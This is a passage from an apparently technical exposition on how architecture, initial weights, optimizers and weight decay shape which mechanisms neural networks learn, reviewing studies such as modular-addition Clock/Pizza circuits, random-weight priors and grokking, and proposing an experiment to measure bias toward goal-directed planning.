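Experiments on modular addition show that changing the learner can change the mechanism without changing the answers. The previous section described a network that learned to add by combining angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the Clock, because it resembles adding three hours to ten o'clock and getting one o'clock. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found another method, which they call the Pizza.

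The Pizza also places the numbers around a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum from the line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, whereas the Clock has to multiply the inputs' coordinates.

The Pizza has trouble adding numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but near-opposites still cause errors. The network overcame this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 91.4% with three, while the complete network got them all right.

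Zhong and colleagues could switch between the methods by changing the network's attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much information each position takes from the others. They mixed ordinary attention with a version that weights all positions equally. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock rather than the Pizza, and wider networks needed more of it to do so. All the networks they compared had 100% accuracy on the validation data, so the architecture changed the prior over mechanisms without changing the answers. Some networks appeared to mix the two methods, and only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles by a strict measure.

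Later researchers dispute whether the Clock and the Pizza are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that both architectures implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for identifying a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to several possibilities, and the groups together single out one.

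These findings are compatible with low-level differences between the networks. In one Pizza network, small changes to either input had almost the same effect on the output, as expected if the network takes a midpoint, but this was not true of a Clock network. Whether these count as two mechanisms depends on how detailed the description is. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) similarly accepts that training generally does not determine a network's internal workings, but reports four settings in which models with the same behaviour converged on a compact shared mechanism.

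Whether an algorithm counts as planning also depends on how detailed the description is. At a coarse level, the comparison and the simulation in the corridor are the same algorithm, since both determine which side the lamp is on. They differ only if the description includes the predicted result of each move. A claim that a learner favours planning therefore has to specify a level of description at which planning differs from the alternatives.

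### One image, two networks

The difference between mechanisms is easier to see in networks that generate images. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) used networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. The image therefore shows the network's output at every position, and a similar image can show how any one neuron responds.

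Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and converted it into an ordinary layered network without changing what it computed. They then used stochastic gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to draw the same skull. The two networks produced images that looked identical, but they did so differently. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons formed a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in the output layer.

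Changing single weights made the difference visible in the output image. One weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opened and closed the skull's mouth, while such changes in the trained network distorted the image in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to illustrate, but they also published the results for every weight.

This experiment clearly shows that the same function can have very different mechanisms, even in the same architecture. It is weaker evidence about the bias of gradient descent, because the Picbreeder users found the skull by following whatever looked interesting, not by fitting a dataset. The comparison therefore changes both the search method and its goal. Kumar and colleagues similarly suggest that gradient descent might produce more orderly networks if researchers used it to look for novelty instead of a fixed target.

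Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested how such differences affect later learning. They built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of *x* by adding max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), which is correct for every number. They also trained networks with the same architecture on examples from a limited interval. The trained networks matched the function within that interval but did not extend it systematically beyond it.

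Next, they trained both kinds of network to change the slope of the function from 1 to 0.25 and back, 20 times, using only positive inputs. Then they checked whether the networks still gave the right answers for negative inputs. The hand-built networks kept the function largely intact, while the trained ones lost much more of it. The experiment is like teaching a lamp-follower something new about lamps on its right and then testing it with lamps on its left.

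The advantage depended on how the training target changed. The hand-built networks did well when the slope changed in several small steps, but they forgot more when it changed all at once. They also forgot more than the trained networks when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which doesn't share the original function's symmetry. Lehman and Stanley found a similar pattern with the Picbreeder images. The Picbreeder networks preserved the skull better than trained copies when the new images showed its mouth opening, but both kinds of network degraded badly when trained to add an X on one side.

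In a further test, Lehman and Stanley added spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks, with connections so weak that the images stayed the same at first. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot during later training. So two models that behave alike today may behave differently after the same additional training.

### Several explanations for one network

To measure a prior over mechanisms, researchers would need to identify the mechanism inside each of many trained networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that even a tiny network can fit many descriptions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations.

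They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR correctly without the rest, and found 85. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret its units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that could correspond to its steps. A match counted as perfect only if changing those units altered the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding step would alter the algorithm's output. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total. A successful intervention is therefore not enough to show that a network uses one algorithm rather than another.

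When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) suggests that some of it does, reporting that several small circuits with little overlap can each account for the same ability in a language model. Each circuit does affect the model's output, so finding one is informative, but it doesn't rule out others.

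This is a problem for the sum at the start of this section, which counts each network under exactly one mechanism. Suppose we inspect 100 lamp-followers, and 30 fit only the simulation, 40 fit only the comparison, and 30 fit both. Then 60 networks plan if planning requires only that the simulation fits, but 30 do if it also requires that the comparison doesn't fit. The odds of planning are 1.5 under the first definition and 0.43 under the second. The learner is the same in both cases, so this 1.8-bit difference comes only from the definition.

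Preferring the simplest explanation may not resolve this, since Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They suggest stricter causal tests that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead compares how networks implement their computations, without requiring a full interpretation of each one. In principle, researchers could use this to group networks by mechanism and measure how often a learner produces each kind, but they would still have to work out which kinds plan.

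A natural test for planning is to find the network's predictions for "left" and "right" and swap them. If the network chooses its move by comparing those predictions, the move should reverse. But a broad enough search might find some pattern of activity that reverses the move even in a network that makes no predictions. Researchers could check for this by running the same search on lamp-followers they had built by hand to do nothing but compare positions.

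## Networks sampled at random: what architecture contributes

A network's function is easier to identify than its mechanism, because anyone can run the network and record its outputs. Researchers can therefore estimate a prior over functions directly. They choose an architecture and a probability distribution for its weights, draw the weights at random many times without any training, and record the function that each draw computes. The prior probability of a function *f* is

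P(*f*) = probability that randomly drawn weights make the network compute *f*.

A variant known as guess and check keeps only the sampled networks that fit a set of training examples. Neither procedure uses an optimizer, so any preference among the networks that fit must come from the architecture and the weight distribution.

### Guess and check in the corridor

The two single units from the first section are small enough for an exact calculation. The plain unit gives each position its own weight, while the other unit receives only the difference between the positions. Suppose every adjustable number comes independently from the same bell curve centred on zero.

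| | Plain unit | Unit with subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Draws that fit the four examples | 42% | 41% |
| Fitting draws that go toward the lamp | 6% | 60% |
| Fitting draws that always go right | 72% | 19% |

Relative to the plain unit, the subtraction step creates a bias of 4.6 bits toward lamp-following before any training. For each unit, gradient descent from zero weights always learned the rule that is most common among the draws that fit.

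### Simple functions come up more often

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the prior over functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network 100 million times and estimated each function's complexity by how much a standard compression method shrank its list of 128 outputs.

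Simple functions turned up far more often than complicated ones. The 2018 study *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* had already reported that a function's probability falls roughly exponentially with its complexity. But the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, so even if each simple function is more likely than each complicated one, most sampled networks can still compute complicated functions.

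Mingard and colleagues showed this with a network whose bias they could adjust. When they drew its weights from a narrow bell curve, the two exponentials nearly cancelled, and simple and complicated functions were about equally common overall. When they made the curve eight times wider, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but almost every draw produced a complicated function. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, the network with the wider curve did much worse on the other 64 than the one with the narrow curve when the correct function was simple.

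They then tried to predict which functions training would reach. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits *m* random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^*m*. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 attempts. Their prediction multiplies this by the prior:

P(complexity *K* | data) ∝ P(*K*) × (1 − ε(*K*))^*m*,

where ε(*K*) is the error of the most accurate functions with complexity *K*. The prediction matched the main trends in 1,000 networks trained with a form of stochastic gradient descent, across three target functions and several sizes of training set.

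This is good evidence that the prior affects what networks learn. However, the prediction groups functions by complexity, so it doesn't show which of two equally complex functions training will favour. Training also started from the same distribution of weights as the random draws, so widening the bell curve changed the optimizer's starting point as well as the prior. Mingard and colleagues accept that the optimizer can add useful biases, and think these probably account for much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4.

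### Activation functions

The adjustable network's flexibility came from its activation function, the function that each unit applies to its total before passing on the result. It used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps every number to between −1 and 1. With the more common ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, the preference for simple functions hardly changed when the researchers widened the weight distribution.

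In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for better curves. They represented each curve as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on examples held back from the inner loop. Each round used new initial weights and a new split of the data, so that the curve would also work in later training runs.

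For classifying images, the best learned curves were hardly better than ReLU, and one closely resembled a smooth variant that many networks already use. When the network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned curves gave higher accuracy, and the trained networks computed more complex functions. On 16 data tables, neural networks with learned curves matched decision trees, which usually outperform neural networks on such data.

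They also studied image tasks in which networks tend to rely on a shortcut, and found that different learned curves steered training toward different features of the images. This result is the closest to the corridor problem, where the direction "right" and the position of the lamp both predict the correct move. It suggests that a small change in architecture can affect which of two usable cues a network uses. But these networks were trained rather than sampled, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimizer. The outer loop also used extra examples, so the curve it selected may carry information about the task.

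### How much the optimizer adds

Researchers disagree about how closely trained networks resemble random ones that fit the same data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* found that training and random sampling reach a given function with broadly similar probabilities, but its estimates for random networks used an approximation that requires infinite width. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2023) avoided this by using guess and check on finite networks. They argued for the "volume hypothesis", which holds that, among weight settings that fit the data, those that generalize well take up far more volume than those that generalize badly. If so, almost any method of fitting the data would generalize.

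Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced Chiang and colleagues' result to the initial weights. They used stochastic gradient descent and guess and check to produce 2,000 networks each that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' initial weights, the networks found by gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, and those found by guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller initial weights that practitioners normally use, the average for gradient descent rose to 96.3%, while the average for guess and check stayed about the same.

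The large initial weights had produced large outputs, so once a network fitted the examples, its measured error was close to zero. Gradient descent then had almost nothing left to reduce and in effect stopped early. Guess and check is unaffected because multiplying all of a layer's weights by the same positive number does not change which class a ReLU network of this kind chooses. Peleg and Hein conclude that the networks gradient descent finds occupy only a small part of the space of weights that fit the examples, which contradicts the volume hypothesis.

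These experiments were limited to very small training sets, because a random labelling fits 16 two-way examples only once in 65,536 attempts on average, and each further example halves the chance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used methods from physics to estimate how common different networks are without relying on random draws to fit the data, so they could use much larger training sets. The published version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that the most common kinds of network with low training error generally did better on unseen data than those reached by stochastic gradient descent. The advantage was larger in narrower networks.

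In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tried to reconcile these findings by testing sizes in between. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 and used a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time. The walk increasingly avoided combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. How strongly it had to avoid each combination to even out the visits shows how many weight settings produce that combination. The longest run took 645 hours. The figures below are test accuracies for their basic network on two ten-class image datasets. "Random" means the most common test accuracy among networks that fit the training data.

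| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap mostly narrowed as the training set grew, but for a deeper network on the digits it widened from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 points at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that architecture matters more as the amount of data grows.

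This reconciles the earlier results only partly. Gradient descent or its stochastic version was still ahead in every comparison, by 5.4 to 13.5 points with 600 images, so the study never reached the point where random networks do better. The trend also depends on the measure. In the digits columns, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1 may also behave differently from ordinary ones.

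### Width and depth

The answer may also depend on a network's shape. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler problem in which a learner has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few weighted sums of its entries. In their experiments, the table had 25 entries and the learner received 15 sums. Many tables fit those sums, but the true table had rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of the same row. Nine numbers are enough to specify such a table, so a learner that favours low rank can succeed.

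The learner represents the table as a product of several weight matrices. Alexander and colleagues proved that as these matrices get wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data:

P(generalizes | fits) − P(generalizes) → 0.

This is because the entries in a product of wide random matrices are almost independent, so matching the 15 sums gives almost no information about the rest of the table. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small initial weights succeeds in a two-layer version of this problem, so the optimizer is provably necessary here.

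Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so a draw that fits the sums probably has the right structure. The chance that it lacks this structure falls in proportion to 1/depth. This second theorem holds only for networks with rescaled weights and no activation functions, and only when the true table has rank one.

The experiments on images do not show the same pattern. Peleg and Hein found that extra width helped gradient descent but had little effect on random networks, while extra depth hurt both. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, width usually helped random networks a little. These results don't contradict the first theorem, because the image networks used ReLU, which the theorem does not cover. But they mean that nobody can yet give one figure for the optimizer's share that holds across architectures.

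### Why random fitting networks generalize at all

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) explains how a method that ignores simplicity can still end up with a simple function. Suppose a small network computes the true rule. We can build it into a larger network by copying its weights into some of the units and giving the others strongly negative constants, so that ReLU always sets their output to zero. As in Furman's example of a unit that never activates, the weights leading out of these units can take any value, so one small network corresponds to a huge number of large ones. The copied weights can also vary slightly if the small network tolerates small changes.

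If the small network has width *w* and depth *d*, the large one has width *W* and depth *D*, and there are *n* examples, then with high probability a random fitting network is wrong on at most roughly

*w* × *d* × *W* × *D* ÷ *n*

of new inputs, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For *w* = 10, *d* = 3, *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 10, the product is 300,000, although the large network has about 9 million weights. A similar bound holds when some training labels are wrong, as long as there are few of them. Madhow and Wang acknowledge that nobody could use this learning rule in practice. They chose it because it isolates what the architecture contributes.

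*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that, with smooth activation functions and error-free labels, a network sampled at random from those that fit the training examples computes the true rule exactly after a finite number of examples. That number is at most the dimension of the weight space, minus the dimension of the set of weights that compute the true rule, plus one. If there are 1,000 weights and the correct solutions form a 900-dimensional set, 101 examples are enough.

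Both theorems assume that new inputs come from the same source as the training examples. Like the guarantee for empirical risk minimization, they therefore can't distinguish "always go right" from "toward the lamp" when the lamp is always in cell 5. Yoshida and colleagues' theorem also needs training inputs spread over the whole input space, which a fixed lamp rules out. The construction in *Deep lifts* suggests that a rule needing fewer units will have more copies, which would favour the comparison over a planner. But it gives only a lower limit on the number of copies, so it doesn't prove that planners are rarer.

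A solution can also be rare for one dataset and common for another. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on different fractions of a set of 60,000 digits. They estimated the volume of weight space each solution occupies by moving away from it in 500 random directions until the training error passed a threshold. A network trained on all the digits also fits 1% of them, and generalizes much better than a network trained on that 1% alone. But it occupies a far smaller region of the weights that fit the 1%, which may be why training on so few digits never finds it. Adding data rules out many of the solutions that occupy larger regions. Their method underestimates the true volumes, and the pattern failed in some cases with modular arithmetic and spiral-shaped data.

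### An experiment on agency

All of these studies measure simplicity or accuracy. The same method could measure a bias toward agency:

1. Choose a task whose training examples leave the goal open, such as a grid in which the lamp always stands by the right-hand wall. Choose test situations with the lamp elsewhere.
2. Name a measure of goal-directedness and a cut-off. MEG, the comparison with random choice described earlier, would work if the named goal is to approach the lamp and a separate check excludes networks that avoid it.
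3. Draw random weights for two architectures until each has produced, say, 1,000 networks that make the correct move in every training situation.
4. Score every network on the test situations and compare the odds of passing the cut-off.
5. Train both architectures on the same examples, starting from the same weight distributions, and score the results in the same way.

The researcher would have to choose the goal before sampling, because the same behaviour can score higher for a narrower goal. MacDermott and colleagues describe a policy that always headed for the same part of a wide goal region. A researcher who chose the region after sampling could favour either architecture.

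Xu and Rivera's ratio would be harder to use, because its baseline draws uniformly from all policies, most of which are irregular tables. Random networks already tend to compute regular functions, so a classifier trained on that contrast might give these networks high scores for regularity alone. MEG needs a similar check of whether lamp-following is more common than other functions that fit the data and compress equally well. If it is not, a general preference for simplicity would explain its frequency.

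Suppose that 30% of random networks with one architecture pass and 10% with the other do. The first architecture then has a bias of about 1.9 bits relative to the second, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.3. If the trained networks differ by a similar amount, the architecture is enough to explain the difference. If the trained networks don't differ, the optimizer has cancelled the effect, and random sampling would be a poor guide to what training produces. If instead the random networks score alike but the trained ones don't, the cause would lie in how the optimizer works with each architecture.

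If none of the 1,000 networks passed, the true share of random networks that pass would probably be below 0.3%. Training could still favour goal-directed solutions, since Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent reached networks that are rare among random draws. Because MEG scores behaviour, none of these outcomes would show whether a network plans.

It is unclear whether anyone has run such an experiment. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (2020) has a similar design. It describes drawing 10,000 random networks for each of three small architectures and giving each network 20 attempts at a task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. But it scores the networks by reward, and a network can earn a high reward by reacting to the pole's angle in a fixed way.

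## Training experiments on initial weights, optimizer and regularization

Training experiments can show how the parts of a learner work together during training, which random sampling cannot do because it leaves out the optimizer. Researchers change one factor, hold the others fixed and compare the results over many seeds. If lamp-followers become more common when only the initial weights change, the new initial weights caused the increase.

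This comparison shows only what the change does with the optimizer and regularization the researchers used. To learn whether the effect is more general, they have to train networks with every combination of settings. The invented figures below give the share of runs that end in a lamp-follower.

| | No weight decay | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Large initial weights | 10% | 10% |
| Small initial weights | 10% | 90% |

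Shrinking the initial weights has no effect alone, and neither does adding weight decay. Together they raise the odds from 1/9 to 9, a bias of 6.3 bits. If we shrink the initial weights first and then add weight decay, all 6.3 bits appear at the second step and seem to come from weight decay. In the opposite order, they seem to come from the initial weights. More seeds would not resolve this, because the bias comes only from the two changes together.

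Sometimes the credit can be divided between the two changes. Suppose the share of lamp-followers is 20% with neither change, 33% with small initial weights alone, 50% with weight decay alone and 67% with both. Small initial weights then double the odds with or without weight decay, which adds 1 bit, and weight decay quadruples the odds with or without small initial weights, which adds 2 bits. This division depends on measuring in bits, because small initial weights add 13 percentage points without weight decay and 17 with it.

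Crossing gets expensive quickly. Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, or 3,200 training runs at 100 seeds per combination.

### Initial weights from earlier training

Bencomo and colleagues, whose study the first section introduced, prepared initial weights by meta-learning, which tunes a network's starting point over many practice tasks. In each task, the network takes one training step on a few examples. Its error on other examples from the same task then guides a change to the starting weights. Meta-learning thus looks for the initial weights θ and step sizes α that minimize

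average over tasks of test error(θ − α × gradient of training error at θ).

In the concept-learning task from the first section, the architectures performed much more similarly after one training step from meta-learned weights than after 200 steps from random weights. With 15 examples instead of five, given either as images or as strings of bits, the gap between the best and worst fell from 4.9 points to 1.0.

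The architectures were the same in both conditions, so much of the original gap, which we might have called an architectural bias, came from combining them with random weights and ordinary training steps. A claim that an architecture favours some kind of solution is therefore incomplete without a description of how training starts.

Meta-learning did not always close the gap between architectures. In another task, networks had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after five examples of each. Meta-learning raised a transformer's accuracy from 11.9% to 89.6%, well above the 73.6% that a convolutional network reached from random weights. It raised the accuracy of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, only from 8.3% to 26.0%. When the practice tasks used only ancient alphabets, the transformer fell to 55.4%, but the convolutional network still reached 89.8%.

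All the architectures failed on tasks very different from those they were meta-trained on. In one experiment, they had to learn a remainder function, such as the remainder after dividing by 7, from noisy examples. They were meta-trained on divisors from 1 to 20 and then tested on divisors from 21 to 40. One set of LSTMs had a mean squared error of 0.018 on the familiar divisors and 112.8 on the new ones, even though the examples covered every whole number in the range. Starting from random weights, the same architecture had an error of 37.6 after one step and 21.8 after ten. Plots show a meta-trained LSTM fitting curves like those from its meta-training, despite clear evidence for a different function. Meta-learning had given these networks a strong bias that was wrong for the new tasks.

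Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except when a network must generalize far beyond its practice tasks. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present evidence that architecture also matters. They changed only a transformer's non-linear functions. They tuned these functions on one task, froze them, and then trained new copies of the network from random weights. The new architectures learned to add four-digit numbers and do nested arithmetic two to three times as fast as a standard transformer. On some tasks, results also varied much less between seeds. But many of the tuned architectures did worse than the standard one on tasks they had not been tuned for.

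The two results are compatible. Well-chosen initial weights can make up for many differences in architecture, and small differences in architecture can matter a lot when the weights start random. Both methods carry information from earlier tasks into the learner. Whether this counts as inductive bias or as data depends on what we include in the learner, as with any training in stages.

Meta-learning on many mazes that no short heuristic solves could probably create a bias toward planning. The failure on new divisors suggests that such a bias might work well on similar mazes but hurt performance elsewhere. This is conjecture, since neither study involved actions or goals.

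### The scale of random initial weights

The typical size of the initial random weights can also determine which of two rules a network learns. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers on sequences in which two symbols follow a number. Each symbol means add 5, add 1, subtract 2 or subtract 8, and the network has to apply both operations in order.

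There are 16 ordered pairs of operations. The training data gave correct answers for 14 of them and a deliberately wrong answer for "subtract 2, then subtract 8", which took away 6 instead of 10. It left out "subtract 8, then subtract 2". If the starting number is 50, a network that composes the two operations will answer 40 for the missing pair, while one that has memorized the wrong answer and ignores the order will answer 44. Both networks fit the training data, so which answer a trained network gives reveals a bias.

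Networks with small initial weights tended to output 40, while those with larger initial weights tended to output 44. Deep networks with very large initial weights did badly even on new examples of pairs seen in training. In the two-layer networks that Zhang and colleagues inspected, the initial weights of layers with 400 inputs had a standard deviation of about 0.008 in one case and 0.05 in the other.

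The mechanisms also differed. In the network that ignored order, the first layer merged the two symbols, so it represented reversed pairs almost identically, and the second layer combined the result with the number. In the composing network, the first layer combined the number with each symbol separately, and the second layer combined the results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with small initial weights has to build up its capacity during training, so it learns the four single operations because they require the least capacity. In their account, a network with larger initial weights has enough capacity to learn the ten unordered pairs.

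For each seed, the researchers trained with nine learning rates and kept the best accuracy for each of the two answers, so these results show what a given scale can produce, not how often it does. In a separate test, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay also made composition more common. On more realistic language tasks, the researchers compared small initial weights plus strong weight decay against large initial weights plus weak weight decay. The first combination generalized better, but because both settings changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

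In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) held weight decay fixed and varied the scale of the initial weights. Networks with the largest initial weights memorized examples, those with smaller ones handled new numbers with familiar pairs, and those with the smallest handled unfamiliar pairs.

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, tested every combination of six initial scales and six strengths of weight decay, using three seeds for each. The task was again to apply two operations in order, but each operation was a random reshuffling of 16 symbols. Without weight decay, accuracy on unfamiliar pairs was between 13% and 17% at every scale, which Ali counts as chance. With moderate weight decay, it reached 90%. Much as in the invented table, the scale had almost no effect without weight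 decay.

Ali also found that moderate initial weights worked better than small ones. In a further test with 12 seeds per scale, all 12 networks with moderate initial weights got at least 84% of unfamiliar pairs right. When the initial weights were a little under half that size, only eight of 12 got more than half right. A possible explanation comes from Ali's simplified mathematical model, in which the composing solution grows at a rate proportional to the square of the initial scale, while memorization grows at a rate that does not depend on it. Halving the scale therefore makes the composing solution grow a quarter as fast, and training may end before it catches up with memorization.

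This only partly conflicts with the earlier finding. In units of 1 ÷ √(number of inputs), the smallest initial weight scale in Ali's 12-seed test was 0.5, while Zhang and colleagues' composing network started at about 0.17. The tasks and training lengths also differed, so whether composition becomes more common or rarer as weights shrink may depend on the setting.

The timing of weight decay mattered as much as its strength. Ali concentrated the same total amount of weight decay into 5,000 of 20,000 training steps. Accuracy was 93% with the best timing, compared with 91% for weaker decay throughout training. It was 15% when decay was applied only during the first or last 5,000 steps. Starting the early period 100 steps later raised average accuracy to 61%. The effect also appeared with stochastic gradient descent, but not in modular addition, where constant weight decay worked better. Assigning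 a "share" to weight decay would therefore require specifying when it acts as well as how strong it is.

Planning resembles these tasks in that a planner reuses the same predictions about moves for many goals. A scale that favours reusable operations might therefore favour planning over stored responses, though none of these studies tested for planning. Reusable operations also need not involve planning, since the comparison in the corridor is reusable too, and a network can compose two operations without considering alternatives.

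### Optimizers and the solutions they reach

The choice of optimizer hardly matters for the corridor's single units. If weight decay applies to all the parameters, the total error has only one minimum, and every optimizer that converges reaches it from any starting weights. At that minimum, each unit follows the same rule it learned without weight decay.

Networks with several layers usually have many minima, and different optimizers can lead to different ones. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should choose optimizers for the kind of solution they produce as well as for speed. It compares stochastic gradient descent, which uses the same step size for every weight; AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately; and Shampoo, which also takes into account how a change in one weight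 affects the gradients of others.

In the first experiment, small networks learned to recognize three versions of a set of handwritten digits, one after another, each with the pixels shuffled differently. In each of ten trials, all three optimizers started from the same weights. At the end, the networks trained with Shampoo did best on average over the three versions. The researchers attribute this to less forgetting, because they had stopped training on each version when test error was lowest. Shampoo's networks also represented the images in fewer dimensions.

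In the second experiment, networks learned the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Networks trained with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, were accurate only on the last pair, while those trained with Shampoo still recognized some of the earlier digits. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference.

Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to methodological contributions. The final networks also differed in how well they fitted the earlier digits, so the optimizers did not differ only in which fitting solution they reached. The difference in dimensions is still evidence that the optimizer can affect a network's internal organization when the architecture and initial weights stay the same.

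They also point out that we can sometimes attribute the same bias to either the optimizer or the architecture. Suppose each weight θ in a network is the square of an adjustable number φ. A small gradient step changes φ in proportion to 2φ, which changes θ in proportion to 4φ², or 4θ. A weight of 0.01 therefore moves only a hundredth as fast as a weight of 1 when both have the same gradient. We could get the same behaviour by training the weights directly and multiplying each update by the size of the weight. Either way, small weights tend to stay small and training favours solutions that use few connections, so whether we attribute the bias to the architecture or the optimizer is only a choice of description.

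The training data can reverse which optimizer does better. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that stochastic gradient descent tends to learn simple features, while Adam learns a richer set that holds up better under some changes in the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes an experiment on images of digits in which one extra pixel also predicted the answer during training. Stochastic gradient descent did better than Muon, a newer optimizer that learns features more evenly, when the pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright. The paper's explanation is that stochastic gradient descent concentrates on the dominant feature, which was the digit when the pixel was faint and the misleading pixel when it was bright.

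By analogy, an optimizer that learns several features at once might learn the position of a goal even when a fixed response already fits most of the data, which could make goal-seeking behaviour more common. The idea that it would also make planning more common is a separate conjecture.

### Weight decay and efficient circuits

Of these factors, weight decay has had its effect on a network's mechanism explained in the most detail. The network described earlier that learned addition modulo 113 memorized its training examples long before it worked on new ones, a delay called "grokking". Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that weight decay gradually replaces the memorizing circuit with one that gives the same answers on the training examples using smaller weights.

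After a network has answered every training example correctly, it can still reduce its error by increasing its outputs, which makes its answers more confident. This usually requires larger weights, and weight decay penalizes them:

total loss = error on the examples + (α ÷ 2) × sum of squared weights.

A circuit is efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. When two circuits both fit the data, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the efficient one and weakening the other.

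The number of examples determines which circuit is more efficient. In a two-layer ReLU network without added constants, doubling every weight multiplies both the output and the sum of squared weights by four, so the ratio of that sum to the output is fixed for each circuit. Suppose this ratio is 100 for a general method of addition, and 2 per stored example for memorization. Memorization is then more efficient with fewer than 50 examples, and the general method with more. The strength of weight decay, α, scales the penalty on both circuits equally, so it does not change this threshold.

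Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers. To study memorization, they trained networks on random answers and found that larger datasets required larger weights to produce the same outputs. The general method did not need larger weights as the dataset grew.

They then took networks that had learned to add correctly and continued training them on only part of the data. Below a critical number of examples, the networks went back to memorizing, and their accuracy on other examples fell from perfect to near zero. The drop came at about the same number of examples for every strength of weight decay, as predicted. Near the critical number, the two circuits could also coexist. In at least six of 200 runs started from scratch, accuracy rose late in training but ended at a middling level.

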